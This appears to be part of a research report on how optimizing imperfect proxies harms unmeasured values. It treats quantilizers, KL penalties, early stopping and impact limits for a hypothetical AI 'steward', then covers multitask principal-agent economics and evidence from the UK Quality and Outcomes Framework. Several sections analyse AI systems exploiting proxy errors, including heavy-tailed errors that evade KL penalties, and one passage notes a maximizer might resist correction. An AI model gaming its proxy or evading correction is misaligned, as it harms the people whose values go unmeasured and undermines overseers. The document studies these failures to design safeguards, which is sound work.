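The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the baseline's. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary official.

The quantilizer doesn't use the harm c when it chooses, so the bound holds for every possible harm. It covers neighbourhood ties, the queue at the counter and anything else people might care about, whether or not they ever realize it. If officials would destroy something like the queue in one decision out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most one out of 100. An indicator can't provide such a general bound, because somebody has to choose what it measures.

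The quantilizer also gets the highest expected proxy score of any system with this guarantee. The bound must hold for every possible harm, including one that only a single action causes, so a system can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does. Within that limit, a system maximizes its expected score by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as possible, which is what a quantilizer does.

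A steward that drafts n plans as an official would and carries out the best one satisfies a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, because it can choose only from its drafts. This requires a system that can draft plans as officials do. Training a system to act as a quantilizer by itself is harder, and a contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter says that how to do it is an open problem.

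### A choice among 1,000 plans

Suppose officials are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans for the region. Twenty of the plans would ruin something that people value but don't measure, and those twenty have the highest proxy scores. An official picking at random would choose a ruinous plan 2 per cent of the time, while a maximizer would always choose one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses a ruinous one 20 per cent of the time. With q = 0.5 it picks from the top 500, and the figure falls to 4 per cent. These are the highest rates the bound allows, because a quantilizer does worst when all the ruinous plans are at the top.

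If 300 plans meet a satisficer's threshold, it could fail between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on how it searches. If it picked one of the 300 at random, it would be a quantilizer with q = 0.3 and would fail 6.7 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the assembly adds five indicators. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing each ruinous plan, and an exposed plan loses enough points to fall out of the top 500. A ruinous plan escapes all five with probability 1/32, so on average 0.625 of the twenty remain at the top. The maximizer fails if even one remains, which happens with probability 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47 per cent. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 still chooses among 100 plans and fails about 0.6 per cent of the time. It is now safer than ordinary officials, because the indicators remove plans that officials sometimes choose.

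If none of the indicators can detect the value, all twenty plans stay at the top, and the failure rates return to 100 per cent for the maximizer and 20 per cent for the quantilizer. A mixed case is probably more realistic. For example, ten of the plans might ruin neighbourhood ties, which each of the five indicators has some chance of detecting, while the other ten ruin the queue, which none can detect.

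| Chance of ruining an unmeasured value | No added indicators | Five indicators that can detect all the harm | Five indicators that can detect harm to ties but not to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 47% | 100% |

In the mixed case, the indicators nearly halve the quantilizer's failure rate but don't reduce the maximizer's. One undetected harmful plan at the top of the ranking makes the maximizer fail, but it adds only one percentage point to the failure rate of a quantilizer that chooses among 100 plans. When the indicators can detect all the harm, a maximizer needs seven indicators to do better than a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and no indicators, and twelve to do better than the same quantilizer with five indicators. These figures assume that the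 indicators fail independently. In practice, indicators that draw on the same surveys or registers would tend to miss the same plans.

The quantilizer is safer because it gives up some of the gain. Its average choice scores higher than about 95 per cent of officials' plans with q = 0.1, and higher than about 75 per cent with q = 0.5. Small risks accumulate over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 4 per cent chance of producing a ruinous plan, the chance of at least one in ten independent decisions is about 34 per cent. At 20 per cent per decision, it is 89 per cent, and for ordinary officials it is 18 per cent. A cautious quantilizer is therefore a reasonable choice for a few important decisions, but over a long period even a low failure rate could do the region great harm.

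### What the baseline has to provide

The bound limits harm to a multiple of the baseline's harm, so it protects little if the baseline is already harmful. If officials neglect neighbourhood ties in 30 per cent of their decisions, a limit of ten times that rate exceeds 100 per cent and rules nothing out. Marklund and colleagues explain why even a very unskilled baseline can be safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might cause a catastrophe. But random behaviour is no use as a baseline for a steward, because even the best tenth of it would achieve nothing useful. A good baseline has to be competent as well as mild, and finding one for government is a separate problem.

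The bound also protects values that ordinary conduct rarely damages better than values it only occasionally creates. Suppose one official in twenty takes the time to settle a quarrel at the counter. If we count each missed opportunity as a harm, the baseline causes that harm 95 per cent of the time, and the bound allows the quantilizer to cause it every time. If the proxy rewards fast service, the top tenth of conduct may include no settled quarrels.

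A subtler problem arises when harm depends on several decisions together. Suppose a region has ten clinics and could cope as long as one stayed open. Officials close each clinic with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others, so they would close all ten about once in 10 billion cases. Closing a clinic always improves the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides about each clinic separately chooses from the tenth of officials' actions that score best on the proxy, which are all closures, so it is certain to close all ten clinics. Each decision satisfies the bound, because the probability of closure rises by the permitted factor of ten, from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. But these increases multiply across the ten decisions, making the loss of every clinic 10 billion times as likely.

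The solution is to quantilize once over the whole programme of ten decisions. The chance of closing every clinic is then at most one in a billion, and the steward usually closes two or three. But this requires a baseline for entire programmes, perhaps covering many years of policy, which is much harder to establish than one for individual decisions. It also makes the steward far less ambitious, because officials rarely make many unusual choices at once.

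*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* suggests that quantilizers might also be easier to control or redirect once people discover a mistake in the proxy, whereas a maximizer could try to get around the correction. The bound offers some support for this, provided that ordinary officials hardly ever resist correction.

### Goldilocks' Law

Regularization doesn't cut off low-scoring options as a quantilizer does. With a KL penalty, the steward chooses its probabilities P(a) to maximize

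λ · (expected proxy score) − KL(P, b).

Here λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the steward copies the baseline, and as λ grows, the steward approaches a maximizer. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to b(a) · e^(λ · score), which *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* calls a Boltzmann optimizer. If scores range from 0 to 1, no action can become more than e^λ times as likely as in the baseline. A KL penalty on a score with a limited range therefore gives the same kind of protection as a quantilizer. With λ at 2.3, the expected harm to any value is at most about ten times the baseline's.

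Marklund and colleagues use this setup to prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline picks at random among the policies that would be best for an agent with no specific information about the world or about people's preferences. However low the limit on how much information a proxy contains about those preferences, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ together do better than the baseline on average. The only condition is that some baseline policies are actually better than others.

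When the optimization pressure λ is close to zero, true value changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and the proxy across the baseline's actions. So if better actions tend to score slightly higher on the proxy, a little pressure increases true value. In the theorem, this can happen even when much more pressure would be catastrophic.

However, the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, not how to find them. The 1,000 plans show why the choice of pressure matters. Suppose 880 of them score 0 and are worth 0, 100 score 1 and are worth 1, and the 20 ruinous ones score 2 but are worth −1 because of what they destroy. With no pressure, the average plan is worth 0.08. The average peaks at 0.103 when λ is about 0.7, falls back to 0.08 at about 1.2, and approaches −1 as λ increases.

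If the ruinous plans are worth −3 instead, even the slightest pressure makes people worse off. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so the steward behaves identically at any given λ. The best pressure depends on how much people would mind losing the unmeasured value. An assembly can try to estimate this for neighbourhood ties, but not for a value nobody has thought of.

Marklund and colleagues interpret both KL regularization and early stopping as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment. They point out that such limits also reduce how much good the agent can do, and call reducing risk without this loss an important open problem.

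### When a KL penalty fails

A limit on total KL divergence can let a rare action become far more likely than a limit on each action's increase in probability would. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every action it keeps ten times as likely, which gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Suppose designers instead allow the steward any behaviour within 2.3 nats of the baseline, and the steward finds a ruinous plan that officials would choose one time in a million. The quantilizer would choose that plan at most once in 100,000 decisions, while the steward with the KL limit could choose it about once in five.

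The difference comes from the logarithm in KL divergence. Raising a rare action's probability from b to p adds roughly p · ln(p/b) to the divergence, so raising an action that is a thousand times rarer to the same p adds only about 7p more. This is a serious weakness for protecting unmeasured values, because the most destructive plans are probably ones that officials hardly ever consider.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that even a strict KL penalty can fail if the proxy's error, the amount by which it overstates or understates true value, is heavy-tailed under the baseline. An error is heavy-tailed if very large errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases. In that case, a system can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence while achieving no more true value than the baseline.

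For example, suppose the chance that an official's plan overstates its value by more than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion plans. A steward that aims for such an error one time in 1,000, and otherwise acts like an official, adds at least 1,000 to its expected score at a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If it instead aims for errors above 100 million one time in 10,000, it adds at least 10,000 and the divergence falls to 0.003 nats. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the steward can always aim for a larger error less often.

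Such a steward mostly does what officials would have done anyway, so people lose the benefit of having it. They could also suffer a disaster, depending on what the rare extreme plans do to the things they value. A quantilizer would make those plans at most 1/q times as likely as they are under the baseline, however high they scored.

The result is more encouraging when errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve. With a bell curve, each unit of probability moved to an error of size t adds about t to the score but about t²/2 to the divergence, so very large errors aren't worth pursuing. If the error is also independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues show that loosening the penalty leads to high true value. Independence is a strong assumption here, because a steward can often raise income by reducing ties.

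A satisfaction score from 0 to 10 can't have a heavy-tailed error, but a sum of money can, for example if an accounting trick adds billions to recorded income. As a precaution, designers could cap every indicator at a plausible maximum. This would restore the e^λ limit for scores between 0 and 1, or its equivalent for other ranges.

The baseline is also a problem, because nobody knows the exact probabilities with which officials act. Designers would have to train a system to imitate officials from their records, then penalize divergence from the imitator. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is not a reliable way to control an advanced agent. If officials would never take some action, an agent that might take it diverges infinitely from their true behaviour. But an imitator trained on limited records will still give that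 action some probability, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is finite.

For example, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the probability of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a probability of 1 in 10,002 to an action that no official took in 10,000 decisions. Always taking that action then adds only 9.2 nats to the divergence. The estimate is likely to be least reliable in new situations, where the records are little help and the imitator has to give some probability to many actions that officials would reject. The divergence may also not build up over time. Once the steward has started an odd policy, an imitator that takes recent events into account will predict more of the same, so each further step adds little.

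A quantilizer has a milder version of this problem. Its bound applies to the imitator's behaviour, not that of real officials, so with q = 0.1 it might take the forbidden action up to once in 1,000 decisions. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that uncertainty about whether officials would take an action counts against it.

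### When to stop

Early stopping avoids some of these problems because the steward doesn't need to finish optimizing. Karwowski, Hayman, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop in *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it leads to each situation and action. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more of it. The directions of the proxy and the true value are separated by an angle θ.

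At first, the system can move straight in the direction of the proxy, and true value rises too if θ is less than 90°. When the system reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to turn and move along that boundary. True value is still certain to rise as long as the system turns away from the proxy's direction by less than 90° − θ. Beyond that angle, true value might fall, so the rule is to stop.

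Neth's two-good example has the same geometry. People value income and ties equally and the proxy counts only income, so θ is 45 degrees. The steward starts with 3 of each and raises income until idle resources run out. Raising income further would mean moving along the resource limit, 56 degrees away from the direction of income. That exceeds the permitted 45 degrees, so the steward stops, and total value peaks at the same point.

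The rule requires an upper limit on θ, but not a measurement of true value. If a steward measures k out of N equally important values, the cosine of θ is √(k/N). With three out of four, θ is 30 degrees and the steward can turn by up to 60. With 31 out of 100, θ is about 56 degrees and it can turn by only 34. An assembly that doesn't know how many values its list is missing can't rule out an angle close to 90 degrees, which leaves the steward hardly any room to act. The rule also protects only the total, so the steward will continue if a large gain in income outweighs a small loss of ties.

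Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give another way to decide how far a steward can safely optimize. They define a value's sensitivity as the gain in total value from spending slightly more resources on it. Suppose the proxy contains the values with the highest sensitivities, weighted correctly, and the steward never destroys resources without using them. Then, within some distance of the current state, every improvement in the proxy also improves total value, even if the steward takes resources from omitted values.

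For example, if the region has 2 units of income and 3 of ties, another unit of resources produces twice as much income as ties. Taking from ties to raise income therefore makes people better off until the two are equal. After that, people must change the proxy or stop the steward, which they can do in time only if the steward changes the region slowly. They also have to know that the omitted values have lower sensitivities, which is difficult for ties and impossible for a value nobody has listed.

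### Holding everything else fixed

The most direct way to protect unmeasured values is to forbid the steward from changing them, a case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse in Proposition 2. Their proxy is people's true value function with every omitted attribute fixed at its current level, so it depends only on the attributes the designers included. The steward can reach only states in which the omitted attributes stay at those levels. In these states, the proxy equals true value by definition, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value.

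Under this restriction, a steward won't cause proxy failure however hard it optimizes. In the four-value region, it would stop once idle resources ran out, with all four values at 5. The proxy still has to weight the measured values correctly, because the restriction doesn't prevent the steward from sacrificing health for income.

People can do even better if they keep the restriction and regularly revise the proxy. At each step, they give the steward only the two attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and it holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this process converges to the best attainable state. But to choose the two attributes, people must compare the sensitivities of everything they value, so this method can't improve a value that nobody has listed. The restriction alone would at least preserve such a value, if a steward could follow it.

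Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is fundamentally hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Early research on impact minimization tried to avoid this problem by limiting changes to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) that compares the probable states of the world with and without the system and penalizes large differences. Other researchers have tried to learn an impact penalty from demonstrations.

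Armstrong and Levinstein's approach compares the world with the steward to the world without it, which is better than comparing the present with the past. If young people are leaving a village anyway, a steward that had to keep neighbourhood ties at last year's level might try to stop them from moving. Under this approach, it could let them go, because they would have left even if the steward didn't exist. But the steward has to predict how the region would have developed on its own, which gets harder with each year it governs.

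A general limit on change could protect the queue at the municipal counter even if nobody mentioned it, but designers would still have to decide how much each change counts. A new bus timetable alters thousands of journeys a day, while moving the counter's services online empties one room. If they measure change by the number of journeys altered, the steward can close the counter but not improve the buses. A limit strict enough to prevent both would also prevent most of what the assembly appointed the steward to do. To allow the timetable and still protect the queue, designers would have to give a high weight to emptying the room, and they would have no reason to do that unless they already knew what people did there.

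## Economic models of rewarding people on incomplete measures

Employers can rarely measure everything they want from a worker. Like an assembly with an AI steward, they can add another measure or make pay depend less on the measures they have. Economists have modelled this choice as an employer designing a pay scheme for a worker whose effort nobody can observe. Bengt Holmstrom contributed two of the central results, one favouring more measures and the other a weaker bonus. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he moved from models of performance pay alone to a broader view that includes non-monetary incentives and workers with several tasks.

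### When any informative signal helps

The case for adding measures comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979). A worker chooses how hard to try, and his employer can't see his effort, only a payoff x that depends on both effort and luck. The worker is risk-averse, meaning he prefers a certain income to a gamble with the same average. A fixed wage would protect him from risk but give him no reason to try. Tying his pay entirely to the payoff would give him a strong reason to try but make him bear all the bad luck. The best contract is a compromise between the two, and it leaves both sides worse off than if the employer could see effort directly.

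Now suppose the employer can also observe a signal y, such as a supervisor's report. The signal is uninformative if the probability of seeing x and y together, given effort a, splits into two factors:

P(x, y | a) = u(x, y) · v(x, a).

Effort appears only in the factor that doesn't contain y, so someone who already knows the payoff learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Holmstrom proves that a contract using the signal can make both sides better off if and only if the signal is informative. This result, called the informativeness principle, holds however noisy the signal is, so even very casual supervision has some value.

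One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also break down because of a component he can't control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. He then bears less risk from bad luck, so motivating him costs the employer less.

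According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists widely regard the principle as the most robust result in this field. It holds only if the worker is risk-averse, the signal costs nothing, and the employer can choose any form of contract. If pay has to be a linear function of the measures, an informative signal can be useless. The principle also doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, which may be almost nothing. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) study a worker who must also report honestly when a project is complete. They find that informativeness alone doesn't determine whether a variable belongs in the worker's contract.

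The most important condition for unmeasured values is that the payoff already includes everything the employer cares about except wages. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, criticizes earlier models for treating this payoff as easy to measure. In Holmstrom's model, an extra signal helps the employer judge effort more accurately, but the worker has no second task to neglect.

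### When the best bonus is zero

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who has several tasks. They start from the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers paid this way will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and that a fixed wage would be better.

In their formal example, a builder renovating a house divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and careful, courteous work, which she can't. Under their Proposition 1, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

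The proof compares what the builder does with and without a bonus for punctuality. With the bonus, an hour spent on punctuality earns him money and an equally tiring hour of careful work earns him nothing, so he puts all his attention into punctuality, however small the bonus. Without it, he is still willing to work up to a point and doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's instructions.

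The result requires that the cost of effort depends only on total attention, that the builder does some work willingly without a bonus, and that a job done with no care is worth nothing. If the tasks compete less directly, some bonus is usually best. Suppose the worker is risk-neutral, a unit of either task is worth 1, and each unit of a task raises the cost of the next by 1. Suppose also that each unit of the measured task raises the cost of each unit of the unmeasured task by c. As long as the worker still does some of the unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives a best bonus of 1 − c. The bonus is 1 if the tasks don't interact, 0.5 if c is 0.5, and approaches zero as c approaches 1. If work on one task makes the other easier, c is negative and the bonus should be higher than 1.

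These results are compatible with the informativeness principle. An employer can always give a new measure no weight, so having it can't hurt an employer who knows how to use it. The harm comes from tying too much pay to it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider ways to avoid the choice. An employer can divide the work so that one person does all the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a weak one. This helps only if the tasks can be separated, but a worker can nearly always trade quality for speed on the same product. An employer can also forbid some activities, which makes most sense when good work is hard to measure and reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies this way. The activity to forbid is not necessarily the least valuable one, because a more valuable activity may attract more excess attention.

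### The best bonus on a distorted measure

The measures in these examples ignore something valuable, but a measure can also reward something worthless or harmful. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterizes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Gibbons presents a simple version of Baker's model with a risk-neutral worker.

Let f list what a unit of each task is worth to the employer, and let g list how much a unit of each task raises the measure. The worker earns a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of the measure, and his effort costs him half the sum of the squares of his effort on each task. He then chooses effort b · g, which gives a net value, after effort costs, of

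b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g).

Here f·g means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Net value is highest when

b = (f·g)/(g·g).

Suppose a region pays an official a bonus based on recorded income. The official can attract real jobs, or can persuade neighbours to invoice each other for help they have always given for free. A unit of effort on jobs is worth 1 and raises recorded income by 1, while a unit on invoicing is worth nothing but raises recorded income by 2. So f, the effect on value, is (1, 0), and g, the effect on recorded income, is (1, 2).

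With a full bonus of 1, the official does 1 unit of job creation and 2 of invoicing. The region gains 1, but the effort costs ½(1 + 4) = 2.5, for a net value of −1.5. The formula gives a best bonus of 0.2. Effort then falls to 0.2 on job creation and 0.4 on invoicing, the region gains 0.2, and the effort costs 0.1, for a net value of 0.1. With any bonus above 0.4, the net value is negative, so paying no bonus would be better.

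Now suppose the region also counts the invoices. It pays the full bonus on recorded income and deducts 2 for each unit of invoicing, which cancels the bonus that invoicing would have earned. The official does 1 unit of job creation and no invoicing, for a net value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is the best any scheme could achieve when invoicing is merely useless.

Invoicing might also damage neighbourhood ties. The table shows each scheme's net value for different amounts of harm per unit of invoicing.

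| Pay scheme | Jobs, invoicing | No harm | Harm of 0.25 | Harm of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Full bonus | 1, 2 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Full bonus, deduction for invoicing | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The official's behavior and the recorded income are the same in all three harm columns, so the region can't work out the right bonus from its own figures. A bonus of 0.2 is ideal if invoicing is harmless, but achieves nothing if the harm is 0.25 and makes people worse off if it is 0.5. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model, where the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes in the situation can undermine them.

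The deduction leaves much more room for error. It works equally well in every column because it stops the invoicing, so the region needs to know only how strongly invoicing raises recorded income, not how much harm it does. If invoicing is harmless, any deduction between about 1.1 and 2.9 still does better than the best weak bonus. But the region can use a deduction only if someone first realizes that invoicing is worth counting.

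If the measure only leaves something out, Baker's formula gives no reason to weaken the bonus. Suppose two tasks are each worth 1 and the measure registers just one of them, so that f is (1, 1) and g is (1, 0). The best bonus is then 1, because the worker would have done none of the unmeasured task anyway, so the bonus doesn't reduce it. As Gibbons notes, this version of the model rules out tasks that compete for the worker's attention. When tasks do compete, as in the builder's case, the bonus causes the worker to neglect the unmeasured one. A strong incentive can therefore hurt an unmeasured value either by rewarding something that damages it or by drawing resources away from it. The second way is how omitted values fall to their minimums in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Counting invoices prevents the damage they do, but it wouldn't stop the official from neglecting village schools.

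### When an extra measure has value

Feltham and Xie (1994) analysed workers with several tasks and several measures. In their model, an extra measure can help by reducing distortion or by reducing the risk that the worker bears. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, restates their result for a single measure. If r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measure's noise, the best bonus and the resulting net value are

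b = (f·g)/(g·g + rσ²)

net value = (f·g)² / (2(g·g + rσ²)).

Suppose invoicing is harmless again, but recorded income is noisy enough that rσ² is 5. The best bonus falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and net value from 0.1 to 0.05. Averaging the results with a second income survey whose noise is independent would halve the variance and raise net value to 0.067. But if every survey counts invoices as income, net value can never exceed 0.1, however many surveys the region runs, because averaging them reduces the noise but not the distortion.

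If the worker is risk-neutral, a simple calculation shows whether an extra measure would help. Under the best weak bonus, the official does 0.2 units of job creation and 0.4 of invoicing, while the region wants 1 and 0, so the gap is (0.8, −0.4). An extra measure has value exactly when the sum of its responses to the two tasks, each multiplied by that task's gap, is not zero. A count of invoices gives −0.4, so it would help. Another income survey with the same flaw would add nothing, because it gives 0.8 − 0.4 · 2 = 0.

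To apply the test, the region has to know what each task is worth. If it believed that the invoices reflected real income, it would take f to be (1, 2), find no gap and conclude that it didn't need another measure. An unlisted value, like the queue at the municipal counter, raises the same problem because nobody can calculate a gap for it.

A measure that differs only slightly from the existing one passes the test but is risky to use. Suppose a new survey responds to job creation by 1 and to invoicing by 1.9. Paying 20 on the new survey and deducting 19 on the old one would reward job creation alone and achieve the full 0.5. But if the new survey responds to invoicing by 2, the same contract yields −1.5, as bad as the original full bonus. A measure that registers the damage directly doesn't require such extreme weights.

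A measure's usefulness depends on which actions it encourages, so its past correlation with the goal can also mislead when outside events affect both. In an example from Gibbons, a division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price may move together over the business cycle, but a manager who earns a bonus on earnings will ignore the long-term actions that the stock price also reflects.

That depends partly on how the tasks interact. If a worker is risk-neutral, the tasks are equally hard, and work on one doesn't make another easier or harder, the best bonus achieves a share of the best possible value equal to the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, which is 0.2 for recorded income. Budde shows that this formula fails without those conditions on the tasks. In his example, only one of two tasks is valuable but the measure responds equally to both. The squared cosine is a half,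 but because work on either task makes the other easier, the best bonus achieves three quarters of the best possible value. So f and g alone don't always determine how well a measure will work.

Employers do seem to use extra measures against distortion, judging by *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of bonuses for car-dealership managers.

### From a worker to an AI steward

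The informativeness principle depends on risk aversion, which an AI steward doesn't have unless its designers build it in. Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral worker. The employer can let the worker keep the whole payoff in return for a fixed fee, and the worker then acts in the employer's interest. An assembly can't do this with a steward, because the payoff includes neighbourhood ties and other things that nobody measures, so it still needs to reduce distortion.

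The two kinds of extra measure differ even more in value when the official is risk-neutral. For the risk-averse official, adding an exact count of invoices to the noisy income figure raises net value from 0.05 to 0.083, little more than a second survey would. For a risk-neutral official, the count raises net value from 0.1 to 0.5, and the second survey adds nothing. A steward might still benefit from repeated surveys, because picking the plan with the highest score also favors plans whose scores were raised by measurement error.

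Effort costs don't carry over directly to an AI steward either. A worker on a weak bonus does less because effort is tiring, but cutting the reward doesn't restrain a steward that maximizes its score. It chooses the same plan whether it earns one point or a fifth of a point per unit of income. Designers have to supply a substitute, such as a regularization penalty. If the penalty is half the squared distance from the baseline and the proxy has weight b, the steward moves away from the baseline by b · g, as the official would.

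Unlike tiredness, however, the penalty doesn't make anyone worse off. When invoicing is harmless, the full bonus is bad only because the official's effort costs 2.5 and produces a value of 1. If a steward could organize the invoicing at almost no cost, the only reason to restrain it would be any harm to ties, which is the quantity the region knows least about.

Without effort costs, a moderate setting is also no longer the best choice in this example. If each unit of invoicing does less than 0.5 of harm, the steward should optimize as hard as possible, and if it does more, the steward shouldn't optimize recorded income at all. Stopping partway is best only when the harm grows faster than the gains, as in Neth's two-good example, where each further unit of income destroys more ties than the last. This case seems more realistic for a region with a limited budget, but an assembly would have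 to know roughly where the harm begins to exceed the gain.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tasks compete for a worker's attention, whereas an AI steward's tasks compete for money. The steward can run many copies of itself, so work on bus timetables needn't take time away from village schools, but both draw on the same budget. An assembly could follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing jobs by having one system optimize the timetables hard while another, under tight restraint, decides about clinics and schools. This protects the schools only if the first system can't improve its own score by taking their funding.

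Intrinsic motivation is the hardest to replace. A fixed wage works for the builder because he is willing to do careful work without a bonus. A steward that gets no reward for income has no such willingness, so it depends on the behaviour its designers start it from. If that baseline is the conduct of ordinary officials, the steward will copy habits that those officials developed for their own reasons, including settling the occasional quarrel at the counter. Regularization toward a human baseline is therefore the closest equivalent to a fixed wage.

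The homeowner, though, gives up the punctuality bonus because she knows that careful work matters to her. Nobody would weaken a steward's incentives in order to protect a queue whose value they hadn't noticed, so the queue would survive only if the assembly had restrained the steward for some other reason.

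## Field studies of targets in schools, medicine and factories

The homeowner drops a punctuality bonus because she expects it to draw her builder's attention away from careful work. To test such a prediction in a real workplace, someone has to observe the careful work too, and whoever runs the incentive scheme usually doesn't. The evidence on unmeasured values therefore comes from the few studies in which researchers looked at something outside the target, for example by reading medical records or secretly inspecting finished goods.

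### A broad target for family doctors

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the largest pay-for-performance schemes ever tried in primary care. It started with more than 150 indicators, about five times as many as the UN expert group proposes for a whole society, and 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income depended on them. This is about as close as any government has come to attaching large financial incentives to a wide range of measures.

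Practices earned points for clinical care, organisation, additional services and patients' experience. According to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, the clinical indicators were worth up to 550 points. An average practice could earn up to £41,250 from them in the first year, at £75 a point, and up to £68,750 in the second, at £125 a point.

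The designers also tried to reward things that are hard to measure. Doctors earned money for surveying their patients and acting on the results, and for booking routine appointments at least ten minutes apart (Roland, Campbell and colleagues, 2006, *Financial incentives to improve the quality of primary care in the UK*). A ten-minute slot gives a patient time to raise a second worry, but the indicator measures only the spacing of appointments, so a doctor who spends the time recording data for other indicators scores just as well.

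Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Eleven had enough data to compare each indicator with the level its earlier trend predicted. Suppose 70 per cent of diabetic patients had a yearly foot check before 2004, and the share was rising by 3 points a year. The trend predicts 79 per cent after three years, so an actual figure of 81 per cent would count as a gain of 2 points. The table gives the median of these differences across indicators.

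| Difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Care that gained a reward | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Care that never had a reward | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Care that lost its reward | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Rewarded care improved quickly. After one year, 74 of 83 indicators were above their trend, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. This is partly because many practices were already doing well and had little room to improve. Care that started from a low level gained the most.

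### The care that nobody paid for

The middle row of the table comes from Doran and colleagues (2011), which Ho and colleagues include for comparison. The study followed 19 indicators that the scheme did not reward. They stayed on trend for a year, but by the third year the typical one had fallen slightly below trend. By then, the typical unrewarded indicator had lost more than the typical rewarded one had gained, but the two sets covered different kinds of care, so the difference between these figures isn't the scheme's overall effect.

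Most of the loss was in nine of the 19 indicators, which were simple tasks that a doctor can do in any consultation. After three years these were 4.3 points below trend, while the other ten, which concerned treatments, were only 0.2 points below. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this difference if tasks compete for consultation time. It could also be chance, since there were so few indicators and only one study.

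Even a shortfall of 4.3 points is much smaller than the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where every omitted value falls to its minimum. Care that fell behind a rising trend may still have been no worse than in 2004. Doctors also care about their patients for reasons other than money, which makes them more like the system in Wang and Huang's model that partly shares its designers' objective. Three years of adjustment by busy people is also weak optimization compared with the end point the theorem describes.

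Continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) is the value in this literature that most resembles neighbourhood ties. In patient surveys, it declined by a small but statistically significant amount after the scheme began. Ho and colleagues also cite interview studies in which many practice staff believed they were paying less attention to patients' own concerns. Continuity declined even though the scheme took some account of patients' experience by rewarding practices for surveying them.

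Doctors who were paid to record risk factors or give advice on stopping smoking for one group of patients sometimes began doing the same for groups outside the scheme. In these halo effects, an indicator protected something it didn't measure. They seem to occur where the unrewarded work is the same activity with a different patient, so that a habit or an on-screen reminder carries over. A blood pressure check has no similar connection to a patient's chance of seeing someone they know.

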